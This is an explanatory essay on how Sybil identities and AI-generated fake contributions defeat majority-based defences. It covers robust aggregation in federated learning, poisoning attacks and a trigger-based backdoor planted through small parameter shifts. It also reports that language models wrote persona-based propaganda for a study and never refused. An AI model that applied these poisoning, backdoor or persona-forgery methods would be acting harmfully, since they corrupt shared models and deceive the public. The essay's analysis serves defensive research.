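# How AI-generated fake contributions defeat defences that rely on an honest majority

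## Majority-based defences and the problem of fake identities

Ten hospitals can train one model to predict which patients will die in hospital without sharing patient records. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes to the model's parameters to a central server. The server combines the ten updates into one. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, point out that the server cannot distinguish between ten hospitals and one adversary with ten accounts.

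The difference matters because such servers protect themselves with majority-based defences, rules that limit the effect of bad contributions by following most of the contributions, or the middle of them. If one hospital in ten sends a corrupt update, a server that follows the other nine will come to little harm. The server needs no correct answers to check against, and it does not have to work out which hospital is at fault. It does need the honest-majority assumption, which is that more than half of the contributions come from honest sources. If a single adversary owns six of the ten accounts, that assumption fails and the server follows the adversary's updates. Some rules need a larger honest share. *Limiting Duplicate Identities in Distributed Systems*, by Jaffe, Malkhi and Pavlov, gives a third as the known limit on corrupt participants for many distributed algorithms.

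### Updates, votes and documents

The hospitals are using federated learning, which trains a shared model while each participant keeps its own data. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe the training as a loop in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*. A server sends out the current model, each participant trains it on private data and returns an update, and the server merges the updates into a new model for the next round.

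The merging step uses an aggregation rule, a formula that turns many contributions into one result. The obvious rule is the average, which offers no protection. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single bad participant who knows the other updates can make the average take any value. Suppose nine hospitals propose raising a parameter by 1, and a tenth wants the average to be −5. It can achieve this by sending −59. The median, the middle value once the server has sorted the ten, stays at 1. More generally, if *f* of *n* participants are bad and *n* > 2*f*, the median always lies between values that honest participants sent. A rule's breakdown point is the share of bad contributions at which its output can move arbitrarily far. For the median it is one half, while for the average one bad contribution is enough, however many good ones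 there are. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) shows that no formula can overcome the limit of one half, because a rule can guarantee to stay near the honest average, relative to how much the honest updates differ, only if *n* > 2*f*.

Crowd judgements work on the same principle. A company that needs labelled pictures might show each one to five people and keep the most common label. If each person is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five is right about 84% of the time. An adversary who controls three of the five accounts can choose the label. Fake identities can also exploit systems where contributors rate one another. *Fortytwo* (2025), a design for a network whose members answer questions and rank each other's answers, describes the expected attack, in which one operator's identities rank each other highly and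 honest members poorly, and so collect the rewards and the reputation. Some platforms replace the plain count of ratings with a bridging algorithm, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree.

The majority is harder to see with documents because nobody casts a vote. A language model trained on web text tends to reproduce the claims that occur most often in that text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers from documents fetched for the question, the model may receive eight passages and give the answer that most of them support. A designer can add a near-duplicate filter, which removes contributions that are too similar to one another, so that one text pasted onto fifty pages counts once.

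### Poisoners, Byzantine participants and Sybils

Poisoning means supplying bad data or model updates so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In data poisoning, the attacker follows the normal training procedure but uses corrupt data, such as records with swapped labels. In model poisoning, the attacker skips training and manipulates the update directly.

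Theorists usually consider Byzantine participants, a broader category than poisoners, who may send anything through fault or malice. The term comes from distributed computing, and Blanchard and colleagues count stalled processes and skewed data among the causes. In their proofs, they assume that Byzantine participants know everything, including the aggregation rule and the other updates, and can collude. However, they also fix the number of Byzantine participants, *f*, in advance, which helps the defender.

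A Sybil is one of several identities secretly run by a single actor, and Sybils mean that the designer no longer controls *f*. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh note in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* that the standard robust rules need an explicit bound on the number of bad clients and fail if an adversary can create unlimited clients. They also classify Sybils by the data used to produce their updates. "Clones" all train on the same data, "act-alikes" train on different data, and "clowns" make up their updates without any data. These differences matter for detection because clones resemble each other, while act-alikes may not.

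Tertulino and colleagues tested how the number of fake participants affects these defences. They split real hospital records among ten simulated hospitals and added fake hospitals from the tenth round of training. Each fake hospital trained on 5,000 real records with the labels for death and survival swapped, so no generative model was involved. The researchers scored the result by AUC, roughly the chance that the model ranks a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived (0.5 is guessing). With five fake hospitals against ten honest ones, the median scored 0.883, and two other robust rules scored about the same: the trimmed mean, which drops extreme values before averaging (0.879), and Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours (0.889). With ten fake hospitals, the three scores fell to 0.186, 0.191 and 0.113, which means the models had learned to rank patients backwards.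 The experiment used only three random seeds per condition, but the drop is far too large for that to matter, and it occurs where the theory predicts, when honest hospitals are no longer a majority.

### Douceur's argument

The server might try to make sure that each account belongs to a different hospital. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, examines the general form of this problem in peer-to-peer networks that store several copies of a file on supposedly separate machines. It distinguishes an entity, which is an actual participant, from an identity, which is all that the rest of the network perceives of it, such as a cryptographic key that persists from one message to the next. A system can have three grounds for believing that two identities represent two entities: a trusted authority certifies them, the system tests them itself, or identities it has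 already accepted vouch for them. Douceur argues that without the authority, the other two fail.

The only convincing test of whether identities belong to different entities is a task that one entity could not complete for two identities at once, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit or storing a large block of incompressible data. But the test has to be easy enough for the weakest legitimate participant, so an actor with a hundred times that participant's resources can pass as a hundred participants. The system also has to test everyone at the same moment. If it admits newcomers one at a time, a single machine can pass the test, free its resources and pass again under a new name, without limit. Storage tests partly avoid this problem because the system can keep asking for new excerpts of the data, but they then tie up most of the disk space that participants joined to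 share.

Vouching has these same problems and adds others. If the system accepts any newcomer for whom *q* existing members vouch, attackers who control *q* accepted identities can vouch for as many more as they like. Even an attacker with minimal resources can gain extra identities if honest members run their tests at different times. The attacker can present a different identity to each group of *q* honest members, so with 100 honest members and *q* = 5, it can obtain 20 identities.

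Douceur notes that if a rule tolerates a fraction φ of bad identities, and each bad actor can present *g* identities, the rule tolerates only a fraction φ/*g* of bad actors. For example, a median that tolerates just under half of its inputs being bad tolerates just under one in twenty actors being bad if each bad actor runs ten accounts.

The escape conditions are that all participants have nearly equal resources, that everyone tests everyone simultaneously, and that the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of bad actors in the whole system. Douceur thought these conditions unrealistic at scale. His lemmas are simple and not in doubt, so the argument depends mainly on that practical judgement. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reads Douceur as having shown that only trusted certification could eliminate Sybils completely, but notes that he gives no method for ensuring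 one certificate per entity; in practice someone has to do this by hand or in person. That is feasible for hospitals, which public bodies already license, but much less so for people who label pictures or publish web pages.

### Honesty and independence

"Honest majority" defences assume that most contributors are honest and that they are independent, so that each contribution brings some evidence the rest do not. Fakes violate the first assumption, while copies of a single source violate the second even when everyone involved is sincere. In the labelling example, the gain from 70% to 84% came entirely from independence. Five honest people who all copy the same colleague will agree with each other but still be right only 70% of the time.

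*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) describes the second problem in terms of evidence roots. An evidence root is the original observation or source from which one or more reports derive. Suppose three analysts predict that a firm will default. If one uses its audited accounts, another uses bank payment data and the third uses interviews with suppliers, their predictions have three roots. If all three use the same credit-rating report, their predictions have only one root, even if they write different and detailed arguments.

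Counting the reports cannot separate these cases, and Bara shows that reading them cannot always do so either. Suppose two reports give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, where both answers start out equally likely and each report has a 70% chance of being right. If the reports are independent, the chance that their shared answer is right is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), about 84.5%. If one is a copy of the other, the chance is still 70%. The server receives the same two reports in both cases, so no rule based only on the reports can give the correct probability in both. Similar wording can suggest copying, but two people who independently see the same thing may also describe it in the same words.

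The amount of overconfidence this causes in practice depends on how many reports share a root. Bara had a small language model read short invented company memos and estimate total revenue, then pooled the estimates as if they were independent and computed a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one report per memo, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. The reports were model-generated, but they were repeated sincere readings of one document, not an attack. When Bara used the same method to pool 16 reports from 16 separate memos, the range contained the true figure 92.7% of the time.

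Several reports from one root can be worth more than a single report. A second reader of a long document may catch what the first one missed, and in Bara's model each extra reading adds something, up to a ceiling set by the document itself. The two premises need different checks, because verifying that 32 newspapers are real and separately owned does not reveal that all 32 reprinted one agency story.

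### Cheap variety and user-generated data

Majority-based defences used to get some help from the effort needed to write convincing fakes. One person could easily paste the same review a thousand times, but a near-duplicate filter would catch the copies, and writing a thousand different, believable reviews took real work. Generative models remove most of that work. A model can summarise, translate or reargue one text into any number of versions, each plausible by itself. Bara cites work by Lee and Kim (2026) in which differently worded passages produced the appearance of corroboration in a RAG system while evading near-duplicate filters. But a generative model does not supply the identity, so a fake hospital still needs an account that the server will accept. Generative models therefore weaken these defences most where contributing takes little more than content, as it does on the open web.

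The open web is also the source of much training data, and researchers saw the difficulty there before chatbots became common. In *SoK*, a survey later retitled *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) began with how much text large models need. English Wikipedia holds about 4 billion words, while a billion people typing a page a day would produce 10¹⁵ words in a decade. Developers who want scale must therefore take text from users they cannot vet. They reported that social media conversations made up half the training data of Google's PaLM model, and Wikipedia 4%. Some of those users are fake, and Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone. The researchers expected generative models to make this worse, and in the survey's 2023 version they warned that the usual assumption behind defences, that poisoners are a minority, may soon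 fail.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that these defences can fail even when most participants are honest. Most positive results in the field assume that honest participants have plenty of similar data, but what people write varies. Honest users disagree about who is the greatest tennis player of all time, for example, and a poisoner can hide in that disagreement. In the formal version of the argument, 999 users are at one point and a single user is at the opposite extreme. The single user may be the poisoner, or may be honest while one of the 999 is the poisoner. The data are identical in both cases but the honest average differs, so any rule must be wrong in at least one of them.

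For a model with 10¹² parameters and one malicious user per thousand, the estimated unavoidable squared error is about 10⁶. The estimate assumes that honest updates may lie up to a million units from the centre. A squared error of 10⁶ is a shift of a thousand units, or a thousandth of that radius. The unavoidable shift is roughly proportional to the share of malicious users. The result shows that where honest users differ widely, even a small minority can shift the model somewhat, and can shift it further with each account it adds. It does not show that a handful of fake accounts can wreck a large model.

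## Why robust aggregation fails when half the contributions are fake

Servers designed to handle bad updates usually replace the average with the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean or Krum. These rules differ in what they discard and what information they require in advance, but each of them fails by the time half of the contributions are fake. Any other rule would fail there too, unless the server has information beyond the contributions themselves. In practice, problems often start when well under half of the contributions are fake.

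### The mean and three replacements

Suppose that *n* participants each send an update, which is a list of *d* numbers, one for each parameter of the model. Call participant *i*'s update *x*ᵢ. The mean is

(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*

It uses everyone's information equally, so it is hard to beat when everyone is honest, but an extreme value counts in full.

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the median of the proposed values separately for each parameter. If *n* is even, this is the midpoint of the middle two values. To compute the trimmed mean, the server removes the *b* largest and *b* smallest values for each parameter and averages the remaining *n* − 2*b*.

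Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate these two rules can be. Suppose that a share *a* of the participants is Byzantine, and that every participant holds *k* records drawn independently from the same population. Then, leaving out constants and the number of parameters, no rule can guarantee an error below about

*a*/√*k* + 1/√(*kn*)

The first term is the damage from the attackers, and the second is ordinary sampling error. If the share of bad participants stays the same, adding participants shrinks only the second term. With 100 participants, 100 records each and a fifth of the participants bad, the first term is 0.02 and the second is 0.01. Raising the number of participants to 10,000 cuts the second to 0.001 but leaves the first at 0.02.

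The trimmed mean achieves this rate for strongly convex training problems, the best-behaved class, if extreme honest values are rare enough and *b* is at least the number of bad participants. The median can be used without knowing that number and tolerates more extreme honest values, but it adds an error of about 1/*k*, which matters when each participant has little data. In a small test, Yin and colleagues split handwritten digits between 40 machines and swapped the labels on 5% of the machines (0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on). Averaging gave 76.8% accuracy, the median 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%, compared with 88.0% for averaging without an attack.

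A trimmed mean gives no protection if it removes too few values. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) describes a simulation with six participants, two of whom reversed their updates and multiplied them by ten. The trimmed mean had a prediction error of 84.0, as bad as plain averaging, while the median had an error of 37.3 and Krum 20.8. Removing two values from each end would have given the same result as the median, so the trimmed mean must have removed fewer than two.

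The first two rules can also be inaccurate for large models. If the server can assume only a limit on how much honest updates vary in any one direction, the worst-case error of both rules grows with the square root of the number of parameters, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). For a model with a million parameters, this error is a thousand times that of the best known rules.

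Krum compares whole updates. The server first assumes a maximum number *f* of bad participants. For each update it finds the *n* − *f* − 2 other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances:

score(*i*) = Σ ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖², summed over the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest updates *j*

Krum then adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. Blanchard and colleagues, who invented Krum, explained why it compares each update only with its near neighbours. A simpler rule would choose the update closest to all the others, but two colluders can defeat it. One submits an update extremely far from the rest, which pulls the centre of all the updates towards it. The other submits an update at exactly that centre, which the rule then chooses.

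Krum's guarantee requires *n* > 2*f* + 2. It also requires honest updates to be independent draws from one distribution, with little noise relative to the true update they estimate. The noise limit falls as *f* rises. By Blanchard and colleagues' formula, if two of ten participants are bad, the typical distance between an honest update and the true one must be less than a sixth of the true update's length. If three are bad, it must be less than a ninth. True updates get shorter as training approaches its goal, so the condition becomes harder to meet.

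### Ten honest values and a growing number of fakes

In one example, a model has one parameter, and ten honest participants propose 0.91, 0.93, 0.95 and so on up to 1.09, for a mean of 1. Every fake participant proposes 5, and the server gives Krum the true number of fakes as an input.

| Fakes | Share of all contributions | Mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
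| 1 | 9% | 1.36 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 44% | 2.78 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 47% | 2.89 | 1.09 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 50% | 3.00 | 3.05 | 5.00 |
| 11 | 52% | 3.10 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

One fake raises the mean by more than a third. The median rises slowly and stays within the honest range with up to nine fakes, at which point it equals the highest honest value. With ten fakes, it is halfway between the highest honest value and the fakes' value, a number nobody submitted. With eleven, it equals the fakes' value. The trimmed mean stays close to the honest values as long as the server removes at least as many values from each end as there are fakes. If the server removes two from each end, the result is 1.02 with two fakes, but 1.46 with three, because one fake remains after trimming.

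Krum fails one fake earlier than the median. With ten honest participants, *n* − *f* − 2 is always 8, so Krum scores each participant by its distance to its eight nearest neighbours. Nine identical fakes each have eight neighbours at distance zero, which gives them a perfect score that no honest participant can match. Krum's guarantee covers only seven fakes here, but it also survives eight, because each fake then has only seven identical neighbours and its eighth must be honest. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a variant that counts one more neighbour and tolerates any *f* below *n*/2. In this example, the variant withstands nine fakes but not ten.

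A trimmed mean that removes *b* values from each end breaks down at *b* + 1 fakes, while the improved Krum and the median break down only when half the contributions are fake. How large the error can get with fewer fakes also matters a great deal, but the breakdown point does not measure it.

### Why no rule can pass one half

No rule that sees only the contributions can limit the error when ten of the twenty are fake. Suppose the fakes copy the spread of the honest values, so that the server receives ten values between 0.91 and 1.09 and ten between 4.91 and 5.09. The right answer is 1 if the low group is honest and 5 if the high group is. The server receives the same twenty numbers in both cases, so the rule gives the same answer in both. Every number is at least 2 away from either 1 or 5, so the rule is wrong by at least 2 in one of the cases. If the attacker places the fake group at a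 distance *D* from the honest one, that error is at least *D*/2, and *D* can be as large as the attacker likes. Choosing the answer at random does not help, because the average error is still at least *D*/2 in one of the two cases.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) uses this symmetry to explain why accurate estimation looks impossible once half the data are fake. *Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) likewise states that, in training, no algorithm can in general guarantee any level of accuracy on the honest participants' data once *f* reaches *n*/2.

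The argument assumes that the server knows nothing except the contributions. If the server knew that the parameter could not exceed 2, it would reject the high group immediately. The argument also assumes that the fakes resemble an honest group in every respect the server can see. Ten fakes at exactly 5.00 would look odd next to ten honest values that vary, so the attacker has to vary the fakes as well as produce enough of them.

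Swapping roles also yields a limit below one half. Suppose that 80 participants send 0, 20 send 10, and the server knows that 20 of the 100 are bad. If the 20 who sent 10 are the bad ones, the honest participants all agree on 0, and any sensible rule must return 0. But perhaps the 20 who sent 10 are honest, and the bad ones are among the 80. Then the honest average is 2.5, and the rule that returned 0 is wrong by 2.5. In general, the argument shows that the worst-case squared error, divided by the variance of the honest updates, is at least

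*f* / (*n* − 2*f*)

Bareilles and colleagues state this bound for every robust rule. With 100 participants, it rises steeply as the number of bad ones approaches half, from 0.125 for 10 to 0.33 for 20, 2 for 40 and 24.5 for 49. With 49 bad participants, the answer can be almost five standard deviations from the honest average, even though honest participants are still a majority.

When attackers are few, Krum's worst case is higher than this minimum. Bareilles and colleagues show that with one bad participant out of 100, its squared error can be almost as large as the honest variance, about a hundred times the minimum, because Krum keeps a single update and discards the other 99. MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates, has a better guarantee. With 10 bad participants out of 100, their formulas show that the ratio of squared error to honest variance is at most about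 2.6 for MultiKrum, compared with 6.6 for Krum.

The number of fakes needed for a given share follows from the definition of a share. If *h* contributors are honest and *f* are fake, the fakes' share is *a* = *f*/(*f* + *h*), so

*f* = *ah* / (1 − *a*)

Against ten honest hospitals, an attacker needs five fakes to make up a third of the contributions, ten to make up half and 90 to make up nine-tenths. Against a thousand honest reviewers, the attacker needs a thousand fakes to make up half. The number of fakes needed grows with the number of honest participants, so an attacker needs fewer to take over a small federation or an obscure topic with few honest documents.

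### Noisy voters

So far the honest contributors have nearly all agreed. But people who label pictures or judge answers often disagree, and some of them are wrong, so the fakes have a smaller majority to overturn.

Suppose that eleven people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each is right with probability 0.7. The chance that the majority is right is 0.92. This is an instance of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters' errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

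If five fake voters join the eleven honest ones and all vote for the wrong answer, they hold only 31% of the 16 votes. The right answer then needs nine votes, all from honest voters. The chance of that is 0.31, or 0.44 if a coin toss settles ties. Even three fakes would cut the chance from 0.92, with no fakes, to 0.57.

The fakes have to overcome only the margin between honest voters who are right and honest voters who are wrong. If each of *h* honest voters is right with probability *p*, that margin is on average (2*p* − 1)*h*. The share of fakes needed to cancel it is

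(2*p* − 1) / 2*p*

The share of fake votes needed to cancel out the honest voters' lead depends on *p*, the probability that each honest voter is right. If honest voters are always right, that share is one half, as in the symmetry argument. It falls to 29% for *p* = 0.7 and 9% for *p* = 0.55. A hundred fakes can therefore cancel out a thousand honest people on a question so hard that each honest person is right only 55% of the time.

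Condorcet's theorem does not apply here because it assumes independent votes, and the five fake votes all come from one decision. A larger crowd does not fix this if the number of fakes grows in proportion. With 1,100 honest voters and 500 fakes, the honest voters cast about 770 right votes, but the right answer needs 801 to win, and its chance of winning drops from 0.31 to about 0.02. The chance drops because the share of right votes varies less in a larger crowd. This makes an all-honest jury more reliable, but here the expected share is below a majority, so it makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

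### Hiding within honest variation

Honest disagreement also helps attackers of numerical rules. In the example with ten honest values, nine fakes at 5 moved the median to 1.09. Nine fakes at 1.09 would have had the same effect, and no filter could have distinguished them by value from the honest participant who sent 1.09. The shift is small, but training repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times, and the shifts add up if the fakes push the same way in every round.

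*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed how much damage attackers can do by moving every parameter a modest amount, within the range where some honest values also fall. Earlier work had assumed that attackers must send large changes. The attackers could estimate the range from the data on their own machines, without seeing anyone else's. They calculated the fakes with a statistical formula, not a generative model.

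The attack works especially well on Krum. With *d* parameters and honest noise of standard deviation σ in each, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2*d*σ². If a fake differs from the honest average by half a standard deviation in every parameter, its squared distance to an honest update is only about 1.25*d*σ². Krum therefore selects the fake over the honest updates. The honest updates deviate more from the average, but in random directions, while the fake's deviations all serve the attacker's goal.

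In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a fifth of the workers were corrupt and shifted each parameter by one standard deviation. Accuracy was 59.6% without an attack. The attack reduced that by 66% under Krum, by 45% under a trimmed mean, and by 52% under Bulyan, a rule that combines the two and tolerates just under a quarter bad participants. The plain average, which has no defence, did best. It lost 28%, because including the honest four-fifths reduced the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation. The average is still a poor defence, since one attacker sending a huge value would ruin it. The ranking of rules depends on the attack. Krum came first against the crude reversed updates in the aircraft-engine test but last against the subtler ones here.

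Baruch and colleagues also used small shifts to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen signal triggers. With 24% of workers corrupt, the trimmed mean produced a digit classifier that was 95.3% accurate on normal images but gave the attacker's answer every time a bright square appeared in the corner. Accuracy without an attack was 96.1%, so the backdoor would be hard to detect from overall accuracy alone.

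In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), Fang, Cao and colleagues designed an attack for each aggregation rule. In each round they estimated which way every parameter would move without an attack, then used an optimiser to find fake updates that pushed the result as far in the opposite direction as the rule allowed. Against Krum, they put the harmful change in one fake update and placed the others close to it as artificial neighbours. The attackers controlled 20 of 100 devices, and the server knew the exact number, which favours the defence. The table gives the resulting error rates for a neural network that reads handwritten digits.

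| Attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Random noise | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Swapped labels | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Optimised, own data only | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Optimised, all data known | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Random noise had no effect, and swapped labels had little effect except against the median. The optimised fakes raised every error rate substantially, even when the attackers knew only what was on their own devices. Fang and colleagues also attacked logistic regression, a simple model that the rules' guarantees cover, and raised the trimmed mean's error from 0.12 to 0.52. These results don't contradict the proofs, because the guarantees describe how error shrinks as data accumulate only up to a constant factor, and that factor can be large enough to make a model useless.

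Later attacks require less knowledge. *XFED* (2026), a study of attackers who do not coordinate, describes an earlier attack called PoisonedFL that uses only the global model, which the server sends to every participant anyway. PoisonedFL gets its strength from keeping the malicious updates consistent from round to round.

One countermeasure is to reduce the variation among honest updates that makes fakes hard to spot. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) explains that a robust rule is not enough unless each participant also sends a running average of its recent updates (momentum). Averaging cancels much of the random noise, so honest updates lie closer together and a fake has to stay closer to them to go unnoticed. But momentum cannot remove differences that come from the data. A children's hospital and a geriatric hospital will send different updates however long each averages. The server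 can narrow these differences by mixing small groups of updates before applying its rule, though this has drawbacks.

Experiments suggest that such differences remain a serious weakness. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) reports a test with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, and one to nine bad workers that sent updates with the sign reversed. The server mixed the updates and then applied one of four robust rules. Theory at the time put the breakdown point at one half, but training broke down before a quarter of the workers were bad, so with at most three bad workers. Giving each worker only one digit is an extreme case, and most real participants' data overlap more.

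Another weakness is that large federations often sample only some participants in each round, so bad participants can be a majority of the sample even when they are a minority overall. If 20 of 100 participants are bad and the server picks five at random, at least three of the five are bad about 5% of the time. The chance of this happening at least once in 100 rounds is over 99%. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) notes that standard robust methods can then diverge, with a probability that grows with every round. Larger samples make such rounds rarer but require more communication.

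### Arbitrary updates and poisoned data

Swapped labels did much less damage than optimised updates in Fang and colleagues' tests. Boudou and colleagues compared Byzantine participants with participants who can only poison their data, and showed that the difference is more fundamental than a failure to find the best way to poison data.

They measure instability as the most that the final model's loss on any example can change when one honest training record changes. A model with low instability performs about as well on new data as on its training data. For convex problems and one near-optimal aggregation rule, they proved that data poisoners add instability in proportion to *f*/(*n* − *f*), and that this rate is exact up to a constant factor. For Byzantine participants, they proved a bound proportional to √(*f*/(*n* − 2*f*)). With 100 participants, the two expressions compare as follows.

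| Bad participants | Poisoned data | Arbitrary updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 4.95 |

The first column of results stays below 1 while honest participants are a majority, but the second grows without limit as attackers approach half of the participants. The second column is an upper bound, so the table alone does not prove that Byzantine participants do more harm. Boudou and colleagues therefore built an attack that uses arbitrary updates. In simulation, it caused more instability and a larger gap between training and test performance than the best possible data poisoning.

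While they are a minority, participants who can only poison their training data do less harm than Byzantine participants, who can send any update they choose. Poisoned data must pass through the training procedure, which limits the updates it can produce. A server could enforce this limit by requiring cryptographic proof that each participant computed its update correctly from data it had committed to beforehand. The proof would not show whether the data describe real patients, so a fake hospital that trained correctly on invented records would pass. Once fake hospitals are no longer a minority, the symmetry argument applies to them too, as measured failures of federated training with fake participants confirm.

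### What an honest minority can still provide

By the symmetry argument, the server cannot identify the one right answer when half or more of the contributions are fake, but it may still be able to narrow the answer to a few candidates. In the example with two groups of ten, it could correctly report that the answer is about 1 or about 5. Charikar and colleagues study this weaker goal, called list-decodable learning, which Balcan and co-authors introduced in 2008. A list-decodable learning algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth.

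Suppose that 20 of 100 contributions are honest and lie near 1, and an attacker controls the other 80. If the attacker places its fakes near 1, they can shift the honest answer only a little. If it scatters them widely, they form no convincing group. It can also split them into four rival groups of 20, say at 3, 5, 7 and 9. A list with one entry for each group then has five entries, including the honest answer, 1. In general, if a share *r* of the contributions is honest, there is room for about 1/*r* groups of that size, so a list of about that length can be enough to include the honest answer.

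The groups are harder to separate when there are many parameters, and Charikar and colleagues' main achievement was an efficient method that still works in that case. The method requires the honest data to have limited spread but assumes nothing about the fakes. When estimating an average, the best entry on the list has an error of about σ/√*r*, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, where σ measures the spread of the honest data and *r* is the fraction of data that is honest. With 20% honest data, the error is a little over 2σ, compared with about σ when the majority is honest.

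Errors of that size are too large for many purposes, and Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, asked whether a longer list could contain a better answer. For honest data that follow a standard bell curve in every direction, they proved that an error of ε requires a list whose length is of the order

exp(log²(1/*r*) / ε²)

up to a constant in the exponent, and that a list of this length is enough. The length does not depend on the number of parameters. It does rise very quickly with accuracy. If the unknown constant were 1 and a quarter of the data were honest, an error of one standard deviation would need about 7 entries, half a standard deviation about 2,200, and a tenth of one more than 10⁸⁰.

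The list does not show which entry is right, and by the symmetry argument it cannot, because each rival group could have been the honest one. The server needs outside information to choose, such as a few records it has verified itself. The list's usefulness also depends on the question. Five candidate models for predicting deaths in hospital would be valuable to someone who can test them on real patients. For a yes-or-no question, the list contains both "yes" and "no", so collecting the votes adds no information.

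## How generative models produce many different fake contributions

An attacker who wants to outnumber honest contributors needs many fake contributions that vary the way honest ones do. Generative models make that variety easy to produce, though they help more with some kinds of fake than with others.

### Clones, act-alikes and clowns

Two of the three kinds of Sybil that Fung and colleagues describe were already easy to make before generative models arrived. Clones can all use the same dataset. In one of Fung and colleagues' tests, every Sybil held the same real pictures of the digit 1, falsely labelled as 7, so no generative model was involved. But clones send similar updates, and a server can search for that similarity, as the FoolsGold defence does. Clowns, which make up their updates, need no data, and most of the attacks known when Fung and colleagues wrote in 2020 used them. However,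 a made-up update need not look like anything that training could produce, and a clown has no data to use if the server requests proof of training.

Act-alikes avoid both problems. Each trains normally on its own data, so their updates differ for the same reason honest updates do. The obstacle was getting the data, because an attacker running fifty fake hospitals needed fifty plausible sets of patient records. If a generative model invents the records and each fake hospital trains on its own set, the attacker has fifty act-alikes. Outside federated learning, a thousand hotel reviews that each describe a different invented stay are also act-alikes, whereas copies of a single review are clones.

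Fung and colleagues also classify Sybils by how closely they coordinate and how long they stay. Some never communicate, some synchronise occasionally and some do so in every round. A Sybil that stays can build a reputation with the server, while one that leaves and rejoins under a new name prevents the server from linking its past and present behaviour. Generative models make long stays cheaper because the attacker does not have to pay a writer to keep an invented person contributing for months.

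### Goals, variation, checking and feedback

Teams of people used to do all the work of producing fakes at scale, which involves setting a common goal, generating varied items that serve it, checking each item and adjusting to the response.

The attacker's goal replaces the briefing that a manager would give a team of writers. It also leaves a trace that the attacker cannot remove, because the fakes all have to favour the same answer, however much their wording differs. Fakes that favour different answers cancel each other out.

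An operator can produce varied contributions by inventing a different persona for each account and having a model write as that persona. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested this with four small models that can run on ordinary computers, where no AI company can monitor their use. Each model wrote as eight personas with different politics, tones and styles, and replied to 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The models produced 11,520 replies and never refused. The choice of persona affected the replies more than the choice of model did, so an operator who loses access to one model can switch to another.

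Olejnik used a language model instead of an editor to check the replies. It scored how well each reply fitted its persona and politics and classified whether it was a refusal, making 115,200 judgements in total. Typical scores for fit were between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. Some check is clearly necessary, since only 3% to 25% of the direct replies, depending on the model, came within a fifth of the requested length. However, the judge was also one of the four models that wrote the replies, and no person rated them. The scores therefore show only that the model rated the replies as matching their descriptions, not that readers would believe them.

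Olejnik cites a test of 13 models by Williams and colleagues in which people could tell model-written election disinformation from human writing only 42% of the time. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, cite a study of a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, while a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

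Checking may also leave a trace, because all contributions that pass the same check share the features it selects for. Olejnik suggests looking for accounts that keep the same stance and rhetoric too consistently across subjects. The typical persona's political consistency score had a standard deviation of only about 6% of its average. But Olejnik did not score any human accounts for comparison, and cites earlier work that found most models less stable than people in the values they express. Until someone makes that comparison, high consistency justifies little more than a closer look at an account.

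With feedback, an operator no longer needs analysts to study which messages work. If many accounts change their approach at the same time, that may expose them. How much an attacker can learn depends on the system. A social network shows likes and replies to everyone, so an operator can compare many versions of a message. Fung and colleagues point out that in federated learning, extra Sybils give an attacker more influence but no more information, because the server sends the same global model to all of them.

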